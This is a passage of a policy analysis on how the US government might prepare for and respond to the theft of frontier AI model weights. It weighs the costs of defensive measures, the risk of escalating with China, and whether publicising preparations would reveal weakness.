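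Some burdens would not appear in a budget. A power company that keeps manual controls has to train people to use them, and a stripped-down computer system does less for its users. Danzig wanted regulators to impose such losses only on systems critical to national security. To make labs carry more of the expense, Lohn suggests that Congress could require them to prove they can protect their technology before it gives them energy, financing or relief from regulation.

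### Whether it would provoke a rival

The risk of escalation comes mainly from deterrence. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. If the US government sanctioned China over a suspected theft, it could provoke retaliation, and it might later find that the Chinese company had done the research itself.

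Cyber operations carry a further danger because a data centre that runs a stolen model may also handle a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted the government to work out in advance how a cyber conflict might escalate. Officials should do this before they threaten to disrupt another country's infrastructure.

Repairing software and rehearsing a response threaten nobody. Chip controls fall between these defensive measures and punishment, since China already objects to them but Washington can tighten or loosen them without damaging anything. A cautious government could adopt the defensive measures immediately and reserve punishment for cases with strong evidence and serious harm.

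### Whether it would advertise weakness

An official who announces a plan for stolen weights tells foreign spies little new about their chances of success. Anthropic has publicly said that its protections don't cover the most capable state attackers, and the Defense Science Board published its conclusion that American forces couldn't count on their own networks.

Good preparation also makes theft less attractive. In the earlier example, a successful theft cost a state $2 billion on average. The state gains from the theft if it values the model at $5 billion, but not if repairs to the likely targets cut the model's value to $1.5 billion.

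Secrecy about what a model can do may encourage theft. Lohn observed in April that China couldn't try Mythos, so it would have to steal it to learn what the model could do. Officials could reduce that motive by publicly describing a model's abilities and the country's preparations in general terms, while keeping secret which hospitals haven't yet patched their systems.
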